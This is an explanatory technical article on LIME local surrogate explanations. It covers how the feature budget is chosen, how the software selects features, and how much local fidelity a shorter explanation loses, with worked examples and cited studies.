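# How Many Features Should a Local Linear Explanation Show? Sparsity and Fidelity in LIME

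## What is a sparse local linear explanation, and why is its length capped?

A sparse local linear explanation is a short list of weighted features that accounts for one output of a complex statistical model. Nobody can read the parameters of a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees and follow how the model combines its inputs. One response is to leave the complex model alone and fit a much simpler one, called a surrogate, that has to be accurate only for inputs close to the one in question. In a linear surrogate, each feature has a single weight, and a positive weight means that the presence of the feature raises the output. If the surrogate is sparse, most of the weights are zero, so there are only a few features to show.

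The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means the method only needs to send inputs to the complex model and collect the outputs. One of their examples shows what people hope to learn from it. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The LIME explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the Atheism class. The classifier's reliance on such words was obvious from a bar chart of a few words but not from its accuracy.

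### LIME on a seven-word comment

Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A decision tree that is too deep to read classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99, and the task is to explain this prediction.

LIME first splits the comment into interpretable components, the units that the explanation can list. Here the components are the seven words (counting the smiley as one), and a row of seven ones and zeros records which are present. For a photograph, the components would be patches of similar pixels. The complex model may use a different representation internally, such as numerical word embeddings, but the surrogate uses only the presence or absence of each component.

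Next come the perturbation samples, altered copies of the comment. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the default text software makes them. It picks at random how many distinct words to remove, anywhere from one to all of them, then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence. It does this 5,000 times and runs each copy through the model. Five of Molnar's copies are enough to show the pattern:

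| Words left in the comment | Spam probability | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The last column makes the explanation local: copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME computes the weight with an exponential kernel,

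πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where x is the original input, z is the altered copy, D is a distance between them and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For text, D is the cosine distance, which here works out as one minus the square root of the share of words left. The weight therefore depends only on how many words are missing. The figures in the table follow from the default width (σ² = 0.125 in this notation); Molnar's own table uses a simpler measure, the share of words left. A copy that had lost six of its seven words would get a weight of about 0.05.

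The width matters a good deal, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their documents, the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as the width grew. A LIME weight always describes the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood that someone chose.

The last step fits the surrogate to these data. It has a baseline plus one weight for each word present, and the software looks for the weights that bring its outputs closest to the tree's, with near copies counting more. In the five copies above, the probability is 0.99 when "channel!" is there and 0.17 when it is not. A baseline of 0.17 and a weight of 0.82 on "channel!" reproduce all five outputs exactly, with no help from the other six words. Molnar's fitted explanation has the same shape, with a large positive weight on "channel!" and zeros for the other words it lists. (His weight is 6.18,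 so it cannot be on the probability scale.)

### The objective and the hard cap

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the complex model, G is the family of candidate surrogates (linear ones, in this case), L measures how badly a surrogate g misses f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The loss L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbation samples,

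L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

with z′ standing for the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z.

LIME's complexity term, Ω(g), sets a hard limit on the number of features in an explanation. It is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more, where K is the feature budget. Under a budget of ten, a tenth word adds no penalty, but an eleventh cannot enter, however much it would improve the fit. If Ω(g) instead added a penalty for each feature, the length of the list would vary from case to case, because a word would enter whenever it reduced the loss by more than the penalty.

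Because K is a hard cap, any surrogate allowed under a cap of five features is also allowed under a cap of six. On a given set of samples, raising K can therefore only lower the minimum loss or leave it unchanged. The objective does not set a stopping point, so someone has to choose K beforehand on other grounds. Molnar likewise writes that LIME in practice optimises only the loss and leaves the complexity to the user. He considers this a small complaint, because a user always has to settle the compromise between fidelity and sparsity.

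In the lime package, the budget is set with "num_features", which the documentation describes as a maximum, with a default of 10 for tabular data. An explanation can need fewer features, as the one for the spam comment does. Finding the best K features exactly is computationally intractable, so LIME uses shortcuts. The 2016 version picks K features with the Lasso, a regression method that drives many weights to zero, and then re-estimates the weights of the chosen features.

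Local fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the complex model's outputs on inputs near the one explained. The loss L measures this, but its size depends on the number of samples and the scale of the outputs, so people usually report the weighted R², which is 1 − L/V, where V is the weighted squared variation of the model's outputs around their weighted mean. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches every sample, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. The lime package returns an R² with each explanation, and *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied paper on energy systems, averages the local R² over all test cases to judge its LIME explanations. Explanations of the same length can differ widely in fidelity. On the five spam samples, a surrogate that uses only "channel!" has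 an R² of 1, while one that uses only "my" reaches about 0.41, because "my" appears in both high-probability copies and in one of the others. If no deletion changes the output at all, as seems to be true of Molnar's legitimate comment "PSY is a good guy", V is 0 and R² is undefined, even though a surrogate with all weights at zero is exactly right.

### Why anyone wants a cap

If more features can only improve the best fit, the reason for a cap has to be the reader's limited ability to understand them. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect a user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight. They add that what a user can understand depends on the audience. A machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, while a layperson may be more comfortable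 with a few weighted features. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but do not specify how large that is.

This argument is convincing at the extremes, since a list of a thousand weights explains very little. But it doesn't give a reason to prefer five features to fifteen, which is the range where people set K.

Other authors have looked to the psychology of memory for a limit. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, defend sparse models partly by arguing that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who develop an alternative to LIME, cite the same seven items and add a limit of four or five for variables that interact. In their example of an approved loan application, a strict logical justification might list six conditions, including income, debt ratio and length of employment, but they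 propose showing only two. Since six is within 7 ± 2, only the limit of four or five could justify shortening the list.

The seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviews two groups of experiments. In the first group, people judged a single stimulus on a single scale. Listeners identifying tones by pitch almost never made mistakes with up to four tones, but often did with five or more. From these results, Miller calculates a capacity of about six pitches. The same method gave about five levels of loudness, four of saltiness, and between 10 and 15 positions of a pointer on a line. In the second group, people heard a list read aloud at one item per second and repeated it from memory. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words.

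Miller argued that these are different limits and should not be treated as one. He concluded that memory span depends on the number of "chunks", or familiar units, and that practice can make a chunk bigger. One experimenter practiced regrouping binary digits until he could repeat about 40 in a row. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

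Later work lowered the number. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that stop people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger units, and found a limit of three to five chunks, about four on average. Psychologists still argue over how to define and measure this capacity (*Modelling Working Memory Capacity*). Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, studied reasoning instead of recall. They asked participants to complete verbal descriptions of statistical interactions shown in bar graphs. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's news release *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

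None of this determines what K should be for a list of weights on a screen. People in the recall experiments had to reproduce material they could no longer see, whereas a LIME bar chart stays visible and its reader can look at it again. Cowan excludes procedures in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then empty their limited store and refill it, so the count no longer measures the store's size.

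Halford's task also differs from a LIME explanation because it uses interactions, which the experimenters chose because a person has to consider all the variables together. A linear surrogate has no interactions, so the contribution of "channel!" is the same whichever other words are present, and a reader can take the terms one at a time and add them up. The limit of four would apply more directly to an explanation in which one word matters only if two others are present and a fourth is absent.

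A limit on features also can't be converted into a limit on chunks without knowing who the reader is. Someone who has seen a lot of spam may take in "visit my channel" as one familiar phrase, even though a bar chart shows it as three rows. An unfamiliar laboratory measurement with a cut-off value might take up several chunks by itself.

Miller rejected this use of his paper. In 1998 Mark Halpern, an editor of technical documentation, wrote to him because a director had ruled that lists in the group's manuals should have no more than seven or perhaps nine items. Miller replied that neither of his limits has anything to do with "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text" (letter reproduced in Tufte, 2003, *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*).

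Memory may still matter. A person who compares an explanation with one seen ten minutes earlier, or works out what would happen if three features changed at once, has to remember something, and a shorter list probably helps. Rudin and colleagues also give reasons for sparsity that need no theory of memory. Fewer terms make it easier to troubleshoot, to catch a typing error in the data, and to ask how the prediction would change if one input changed. They caution that more sparsity does not always mean more interpretability.

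Miller's work suggests some kind of capacity limit, but experiments with explanations are needed to determine how sparse an explanation should be (Lage, Chen, He and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*). In November 2026, *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a paper on explaining tabular models through typical examples, still called for studies with people to find a tabular counterpart to 7 ± 2.

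The original LIME experiments do not establish how many features an explanation should show either. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in most of them and to 6 in one study, in which people chose between two classifiers. They held K constant within each experiment, so no group of participants did the same task with a shorter or longer list. They left other values of K to future work.

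## How does the software choose which features to show?

Once someone has set the feature budget K, the software must choose which K features to keep. For any given set of features, weighted least squares finds the best weights in one quick calculation. Finding the best set is harder, and statisticians call this problem best subset selection.

One method is to try every set. The seven-word spam comment has 35 sets of three words, which a computer can check immediately, but a document with 100 distinct words has about 1.2 billion sets of six and 17 trillion sets of ten. A program can't safely skip most of them, because how much a feature improves the fit depends on which other features are in the set. A feature that looks useful alone may add nothing once two others are included, while two that look weak separately may fit the output perfectly together.

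Best subset selection is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore approximate the answer with the Lasso. The lime package offers the Lasso and two other approximate methods, forward selection and highest weights.

### The Lasso path and the refit

Ribeiro and colleagues call their procedure K-LASSO. It replaces the hard cap with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The package calls a function from scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, for this step. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, the function minimises

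(1/2n) · Σ (y − g)² + α · Σ |w|,

where n is the number of samples, y is the complex model's output, g is the surrogate's output, w stands for the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, no feature has a covariance with the remaining error y − g that is larger than α in absolute value, and only features that reach α can have non-zero weights. This is why the Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, while a penalty on squared weights would make them small but rarely zero.

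K-LASSO starts with the penalty α so large that every weight is zero. As α falls, the feature with the largest covariance with the output enters first, and its weight grows. Other features enter when their covariance with the remaining error reaches α, and a feature can leave again if its weight returns to zero. This sequence of fits is called the Lasso path. K-LASSO finds a point on the path with K non-zero weights and keeps those features but not their weights. It then runs an ordinary least-squares regression on the K features alone to get the weights that the reader sees.

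The refit is necessary because the penalty removes weak features but also shrinks the weights of strong ones. If the only feature in the surrogate is standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and has a least-squares weight of 1.3, the Lasso gives it a weight of 1.3 − α, which is 0.9 when α is 0.4. Least squares has no penalty, so the refit restores the weight to 1.3.

Readers need the unshrunken weights because they may use them to estimate how the prediction would change without certain features. A blog post in the package's source code, which the site uithub reproduces, describes a random forest that gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of belonging to the Atheism class. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class, so a reader would expect removing them to lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Shrunken weights would have led the reader to expect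 a smaller drop, but the blog post reports that the probability does fall close to 0.31.

The refit can't correct the choice of features. If the path left out an important word, the second regression also excludes it, and may attribute some of its effect to a correlated word that was selected.

### Forward selection and highest weights

Forward selection starts with no features. It fits a separate surrogate to each feature and keeps the feature with the highest weighted R². It then tries each remaining feature alongside the first, keeps the best one, and continues until it has K features. For 100 words and a budget of six, this takes 585 small regressions (100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95), while trying every set of six would take 1.2 billion. It needs fewer regressions because it never reconsiders a choice, so a feature that enters early stays in the set even if later additions make it redundant.

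The highest weights method chooses features by fitting a single surrogate regression with all of them, ranking them, and keeping the top K. The Python code ranks features by contribution, which is the absolute value of the weight multiplied by the feature's value in the input being explained. For words and image patches this value is 1, so the contribution equals the absolute weight. The same is true of table columns in the default setup, where the package turns each numerical column into ranges such as "income above 50,000" and records whether a sample falls in the same range as the original.

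Multiplying each weight by the feature's value can affect the ranking when a user turns the ranges off. If an applicant's income is exactly average, its standardised value is 0, so income ranks last however large its weight is. The package's R port ranks features by absolute weight alone, according to its manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty.

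The highest-weights method can choose poorly because it uses weights from a surrogate fitted to all the features. In a 100-word surrogate, each weight describes what a word adds when the other 99 are also available, but the reader will get a surrogate with perhaps ten words. If two words always appear and disappear together, the full fit may split the effect between them, and both could be left out even though either one would have been a good choice.

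### What the package does by default

LIME chooses features according to its "feature_selection" setting, which defaults to "auto". Hvitfeldt and colleagues describe this option in the R port as forward selection for up to six features and highest weights for more than six. The Python code applies the same rule to "num_features". Both versions use K-LASSO only if the user selects the Lasso path by name.

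The default budget is ten features for both text and tables, so both use highest weights. According to the lime package's documentation, forward selection takes a lot of computation when the number of features is high. That is a reason to switch methods at some point, but the documentation does not explain why the switch comes after six. For a table with 3,000 columns, forward selection of ten features takes 29,955 regressions.

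For images, the default limit on features is 100,000, far more than the number of patches in a normal segmentation, so the surrogate uses every patch. A separate display function then selects up to five patches with the largest positive weights. The surrogate is not refitted, so these patches keep the weights they had in the full surrogate. The R² that the package returns also describes the full surrogate. Someone who sees five highlighted patches next to an R² of 0.8 could easily mistake that figure for the share of the variation that those five patches account for.

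The package also differs from the paper in its final regression. Ribeiro and colleagues describe least squares, but the Python code uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights (with a strength of 1). The refit therefore leaves some shrinkage, though usually very little. For a one-word surrogate of the seven-word comment, with 5,000 copies and the default proximity weights, the penalty shrinks the weight by about 0.2%. It would shrink the weight more if the feature hardly varied among the samples, or if nearly all the samples had proximity weights close to zero.

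These differences affect how far results from the 2016 paper apply to the software. A user who asks the package for ten features, the number used in most of the paper's experiments, gets ten features chosen by a method other than K-LASSO.

### An example with three features

The three shortcuts can disagree even on a simple model. Suppose a lender's model adds two standardised features, income (x₁) and savings (x₂), so that y = x₁ + x₂. Income and savings are independent of each other. A third feature, the applicant's existing credit limit (x₃), has a correlation of 0.65 with each of them, but the model does not use it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all samples have equal proximity weights, and all three features equal 1 in the case being explained.

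The output y has a variance of 2. The covariance between the credit limit x₃ and y is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3, so a surrogate with x₃ alone has an R² of 1.3²/2 = 0.845. Income and savings each have a covariance of 1 with y, so either one alone gives an R² of 0.5. Forward selection therefore picks x₃ first. Adding income or savings as the second feature raises R² only to 0.866, although income and savings together would give 1. Forward selection can't find that pair because it never drops x₃. It reaches an R² of 1 only with all three features, and the weight of x₃ in that surrogate is zero.

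The highest-weights method starts with the full fit, which has weights of 1, 1 and 0. With a limit of two features, it keeps income and savings and gets a perfect fit. With a limit of one, it keeps one of the two tied features, and either gives an R² of only 0.5.

The Lasso also starts with x₃, which enters when α falls to 1.3. From then on, the weight of x₃ is 1.3 − α, and the covariance of income with the remaining error is 1 − 0.65 · (1.3 − α). Income enters when this covariance equals α:

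1 − 0.65 · (1.3 − α) = α, so α = 0.155/0.35 ≈ 0.443.

Savings has the same covariance, so it enters at the same moment, and the number of features jumps from one to three. A program that follows the path and stops before exceeding a cap of two features therefore returns only x₃. At that point x₃ has a weight of 0.857 and the surrogate has an R² of about 0.75. The refit raises the weight to 1.3 and R² to 0.845.

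| Method | Budget of one | R² | Budget of two | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best subset | credit limit | 0.845 | income, savings | 1 |
| Forward selection | credit limit | 0.845 | credit limit, income or savings | 0.866 |
| Highest weights | income or savings | 0.5 | income, savings | 1 |
| K-LASSO | credit limit | 0.845 | credit limit only | 0.845 |

The Lasso result for K = 2 depends on an exact tie. In real samples, one of the two features would almost always enter slightly before the other, and K-LASSO would then return the same pair as forward selection. The result also depends on the direction of the search, because the Python code starts at the unpenalised end of the path and works back until it finds a fit with at most K non-zero weights. In this example, the weight of x₃ reaches zero exactly where α does, so with perfect arithmetic the code would find income and savings at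 its first step. A rounding error, or a model that is only approximately x₁ + x₂, would leave x₃ with a tiny weight at that point, and the search would go back past the correct pair.

When the explanation can show only one feature, the most accurate surrogate uses the applicant's credit limit, which does not affect the model's output if income and savings stay the same. It still predicts the output best because, in these samples, it tends to be high when income or savings is high. The highest weights method picks a feature the model does use, but the resulting surrogate predicts the output less well. LIME's objective measures only fit, so the credit limit scores better. A reader who wants to know what the model depends on would be better off with income, even at an R² of 0.5.

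### When the shortcuts agree

The three shortcuts disagree because features are correlated. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a feature's weight does not depend on which others are in the surrogate. When that variance is 1, each feature adds its squared weight divided by the variance of y to R², so the best K features are those with the largest absolute weights. Forward selection, ranking by the full fit, and the Lasso path all select features in order of absolute weight, and no feature leaves the Lasso path after entering it. For features recorded as present or absent, all three shortcuts find the exact answer.

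If the features are uncorrelated but vary by different amounts, the shortcuts can still choose different features. For tabular data, the package records whether each sample has the same category as the original, and some categories are rare. For example, 1% of samples might share one category, which has a weight of 0.5, and 50% might share another, which has a weight of 0.2. Choosing by highest weight puts the rare category first, but forward selection puts the common one first because it accounts for four times as much of the variation in the output (0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01, against 0.5² × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0025). The Lasso favours the common category even more strongly because the package does not rescale features before computing the Lasso path.

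Only the correlations among the perturbation samples matter here, and these can be quite different from the correlations in the training data. By default, the package perturbs each column of a table separately, so income and savings are uncorrelated among the samples even if they go together among real applicants. The default proximity weights keep the columns independent because they use the squared Euclidean distance, which is a sum over the columns, so each weight is a product with one factor per column. A correlation of 0.65 would require a different sampler, such as one designed to keep the altered rows realistic.

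This makes the default tabular method easier to analyse. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the weights approach values given by an explicit formula involving LIME's settings and certain averages of the model's outputs. With a finite number of samples, some correlation appears by chance, typically about 0.014 between any two columns for 5,000 equally weighted samples. This is harmless in a table with ten columns. With 3,000 columns, the full fit has to estimate 3,000 weights from 5,000 samples, and the ranking used by the highest-weights method can become very noisy.

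For text, the sampler itself creates correlation, because it draws the number of words to remove before it picks them. If one word is missing, the copy has probably lost many words, so any other word is more likely to be missing too. For a document with d distinct words, the correlation between any two of them works out as

(d − 3) / (3(d − 1)),

which is 0.22 for the seven-word comment and approaches 1/3 for long documents. The proximity weights then reduce it, because they give little influence to the copies that have lost most of their words. With the default width, the correlation falls to about 0.01 for the seven-word comment and about 0.20 for a long document.

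A correlation of 0.20 between words is enough to change which ones are shown. Suppose that, in a long document, the model adds 0.5 to the output for each of two words and subtracts 0.6 for a third. If the explanation can show only one word, highest weights keeps the third and gets an R² of about 0.22, while forward selection keeps one of the first two and gets about 0.32. Copies that contain the third word tend to contain the other two, whose positive effects offset part of its negative effect. A fit on all the words separates these effects, but a surrogate with one word can't. The selection rule therefore determines whether the reader sees a word that counts for the prediction or one that counts against it.

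For images, Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same two-step sampling as for text, but the package flips a separate fair coin for each patch, so the patches are independent before weighting. The proximity weights depend on the number of missing patches and introduce a slight negative correlation between patches, about −0.10 for an image with four patches and −0.001 for one with 50. With a realistic number of patches, the shortcuts should therefore nearly always agree.

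### Why a list of ten may not contain the list of five

Users naturally expect a longer explanation to keep the features of the shorter one and add some less important ones. A user who was explaining a LightGBM classifier, a model made of many decision trees, found something very different. In a GitHub issue that appears in Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results*, the user first asked for five features and got a plausible list from what looks like subscription data:

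- entitlement_number <= 1.00 (−0.41)
- Annual=0 (0.34)
- Daily=0 (−0.23)
- hist_total_tenurea <= 0.00 (0.21)
- numrenewals > 1.00 (0.12)

When the user then asked for ten features, none of the original five was among them. The new list was mostly sports, such as "SAILING <= 0.00", "JET SKIING <= 0.00" and "HANDBALL <= 0.00", and all ten weights were exactly 0.0.

The switch after six features is a likely cause, since the package uses forward selection for a budget of five and highest weights for a budget of ten. A second user's comment from July 2020 supports this, because the problems it describes began at seven features, where the package changes its method. That user found that explanations with fewer than seven features were "generally incremental and intuitive", that budgets from 7 to 20 gave zeros, and that larger budgets gave either zeros or features that made little sense.

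But the switch does not explain the zeros. Weights of exactly 0.0 suggest that the ten features never varied among the samples, as would happen if no altered row had a value above zero for sailing. A feature that never varies should also get a weight of zero in the full fit, and the highest-weights method should rank it last. Something else probably went wrong in the full fit, perhaps a numerical failure with many nearly constant columns, though this is a guess. One could test the effect of the method directly by fixing the random seed, keeping the budget at ten and explicitly setting the method to forward selection. If the five original features came back, the choice of method would be responsible.

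Another user, whose table had more than 3,000 columns, reported a similar problem in Lightrun's *LIME explain instance resulting in empty graph*. The user asked for 20 features, and LIME returned a list in which every weight was zero. This is weaker evidence against the highest-weights method, because the user's code passed LIME the model's final predictions. If those were class labels and no altered row changed the label, every weight would be zero under any selection method.

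Even if the software worked perfectly, the list of ten features might not include every feature in the list of five. In the lending example, the best single feature is the credit limit, and the best pair is income and savings. An exact solver would correctly drop the credit limit when the number of features allowed rose from one to two, since R² rises from 0.845 to 1. The objective defines the best surrogate separately for each size, so the larger surrogate need not contain all the features in the smaller one.

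With forward selection or highest weights, a longer list contains every feature in a shorter one, as long as the samples stay the same. Forward selection keeps the features it has already chosen, and highest weights takes more features from the same ranking. Under "auto", the list for five features therefore contains the list for three, and the list for ten contains the list for eight, but the list for seven may not contain the list for six. The Lasso path doesn't guarantee this, because features can leave the path. Each request for an explanation also draws new random samples unless the user fixes the seed, so a list can change even when the number of features stays the same.

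A feature's weight can change even if the feature stays in the list, because the software refits the linear model from scratch for each new set of features. In the lending example, forward selection gives the credit limit a weight of 1.3 when it is the only feature, 1.13 when income is added, and 0 when savings is added too.

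## How much local accuracy does a shorter explanation lose?

A surrogate limited to K features can fail to match the complex model's output because the complex model is not linear near the input, because the limit excludes useful features, or because LIME estimates the weights from a limited number of perturbation samples. A low R² doesn't show which of these is the cause, and increasing K corrects only the error from excluded features.

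### Splitting the error

Let f be the complex model's output, g_all the best linear surrogate that can use every feature, and g_K the best one with K features. LIME returns a slightly different surrogate, ĝ, because it works from a finite sample. If E stands for the average over the neighbourhood, with near copies counting more, then

E[(f − ĝ)²] = E[(f − g_all)²] + E[(g_all − g_K)²] + sampling noise.

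The term E[(f − g_all)²] is the nonlinear error, which remains even if the explanation lists everything. The term E[(g_all − g_K)²] is the cap error. They add up exactly because least squares leaves an error, f − g_all, that has no correlation with any feature, while g_all − g_K is just a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Sampling noise is the extra error of ĝ compared with g_K. (This assumes that the software finds the best K features. If a selection shortcut misses them, that loss comes on top.)

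Raising K doesn't change the nonlinear error, but it shrinks the cap error, which reaches zero once the surrogate includes every feature. It can also increase sampling noise, since there are more weights to estimate. With n equally weighted samples, this noise increases the surrogate's error by a fraction of roughly (K + 1)/n. For ten features and 5,000 samples, that is a negligible 0.2%. Proximity weights make this increase somewhat larger because the distant copies contribute little.

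Noise matters more when the surrogate has many weights. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images of documents, found that explanations became more consistent with more perturbation samples, but needed more samples to stabilize when the segmentation cut the page into more patches. An image surrogate uses every patch by default, so a finer segmentation has the same effect as a larger K.

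### What no linear surrogate can capture

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show how a linear explanation can go wrong. A sentiment model scores the sentence as positive, but removing "never" turns the score negative. Methods that give each word a single weight report both "never" and "fails" as positive, although "fails" is positive only alongside "never".

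A simplified version shows how much accuracy this loses. Suppose the model outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and each word appears independently in half of the samples. The best linear surrogate has a baseline of −0.25 and a weight of 0.5 on each word.

| Words present | Model's output | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 1 | 0.75 |
| only one of them | 0 | 0.25 |
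| neither | 0 | −0.25 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 in every row, and its R² is 2/3. Including the sentence's other words would not improve the fit. With only one word, R² falls to 1/3, so in this case the cap and the nonlinearity each leave a third of the variation unexplained. A surrogate that could include the combination "never and fails" would reach an R² of 1 with that term alone.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of loss on real language models. They fitted linear surrogates with the Lasso, setting the penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing K, and gradually increased the number of masked copies. For a 256-word film review, the largest number works out at 16,384. The linear surrogate's R² levelled off, while that of a surrogate with interactions kept rising. Since the number of features had no fixed cap and more copies reduce the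 noise, the error remaining at the plateau is mostly nonlinear. Across their four datasets, the surrogate with interactions was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than the methods that weight each feature separately.

That figure probably overstates the loss in an ordinary LIME explanation. The experiment removed about half of the words from a typical copy and weighted all copies equally. LIME gives most of the weight to copies missing only a few words, and many models are closer to linear over such a small range.

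*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a method called HF-LIME had lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. HF-LIME uses a regression spline as its surrogate, so it can fit curved relationships that a linear surrogate can't. But it also draws its samples differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the spline.

### What the cap removes

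When features are independent and vary equally, each one counts in proportion to its squared weight, so the best K of d features account for this share of the linear signal (the variance of g_all):

(w₁² + … + w_K²) / (w₁² + … + w_d²),

with the weights in order of size. The table applies this to a model with six features, whose weights are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and to a model with 20 equal weights.

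| Features shown (K) | Six unequal weights | Twenty equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 15% |
| 4 | 98% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 30% |

A list of three features is nearly as accurate as a list of six for the model with unequal weights. For the model with equal weights, a list of five misses three quarters of the signal, and a list of ten still misses half. The accuracy lost by capping the list at K features therefore depends on how concentrated the weights are, and no single K keeps that loss small for every prediction.

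These percentages are shares of the best linear surrogate's R². If that R² is 0.70, three of the six unequal features give about 0.66, while five of the twenty equal ones give about 0.18. A user who gets a low R² can check whether the cap on features is the cause by refitting the surrogate with all of them. A jump from 0.18 to 0.70 means the cap was the problem, but if R² barely moves, a longer list won't help. The check needs enough samples to estimate all the weights, and R² should be measured on samples not used in the fit.

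An explanation can account for a high share of the signal and still leave out something a reader would care about. In the first model, a three-feature explanation omits three features with a combined weight of 0.20. Removing the omitted features together would lower the output half as much as removing the most important feature, but they account for only 6% of the signal because squaring makes small weights count for very little.

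### The recall test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on reviews of books and DVDs, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each set. They limited the classifiers to at most ten features per review, so they knew which words LIME should list. They then set LIME to list ten words per review, using 15,000 perturbation samples. It recovered more than 90% of the words that the classifiers used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

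This is a good result for LIME's sampling and feature selection, but it doesn't measure how much local accuracy is lost by capping the number of features. The classifiers used no more than ten words and LIME could list ten, so it always had room for every word the classifier used. With a limit of five, recall could not have exceeded 50% on any review where the classifier used ten words. The test also penalized LIME only for missing words, not for listing irrelevant ones. If a decision tree used four words for a review, LIME could have listed those four and six irrelevant ones and still had 100% recall.

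More recent work is less favourable to LIME, even on the question the test did address. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that LIME can't reliably detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, which rules out correlated features and sampling noise as causes.

### Five weights on 16 datasets

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran's 2026 study gives a better idea of how much accuracy a tight cap loses, because most of its models use far more features than the explanation may show. They trained neural networks on 16 public tables, eight for classification and eight for regression. Converting every column into yes-or-no features gave each table between 12 and 1,652 of them. They explained ten predictions per table, or 160 in total, with a budget of five weights and 5,000 samples. In each sample, every feature had a 27% chance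 of flipping.

Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two methods of their own. One gives the best-subset problem to an exact solver with a 120-second limit. The other is an approximation that repeatedly adjusts all the weights and then keeps only five of them. The approximation's average error matched the solver's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets, and it never took more than about 0.14 seconds.

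Their fidelity error is the average of ¼(surrogate − model)², where the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1. For a classifier, the output is simply −1 or 1, so a surrogate that always gave 0 would have an error of 0.25. They also calculated a lower bound by letting the surrogate use as many features as it liked, provided that the absolute weights added up to no more than five. Here are six of the datasets:

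| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | Exact solver | LIME | Dense lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (classification) | 20 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| Adult (classification) | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
| Nomao (classification) | 149 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.124 |
| California Housing (regression) | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Communities and Crime (regression) | 367 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
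| Cancer drug response (regression) | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The gap between the solver's error and the lower bound roughly measures the cap error. On Adult, lifting the cap removes 0.038 of the 0.152 error, or a quarter. On the drug-response data, it removes 0.015 of 0.018, or about five sixths. By the same calculation, the cap accounts for 16% to 45% of the error on the eight classification datasets and 40% to 83% on the regression datasets. The regression range excludes Medical Charges, where every figure rounds to 0.001.

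For the classifiers, most of the error would remain even if the explanation listed every feature. On Adult, the fidelity errors imply an average R² of at most 0.39 with five weights and at most 0.54 for the dense surrogate. These values are low partly because the classifiers returned labels, not probabilities. A label jumps from −1 to 1 at the decision boundary, and a weighted sum can't reproduce that jump. The nonlinear error should usually be smaller when LIME explains a probability.

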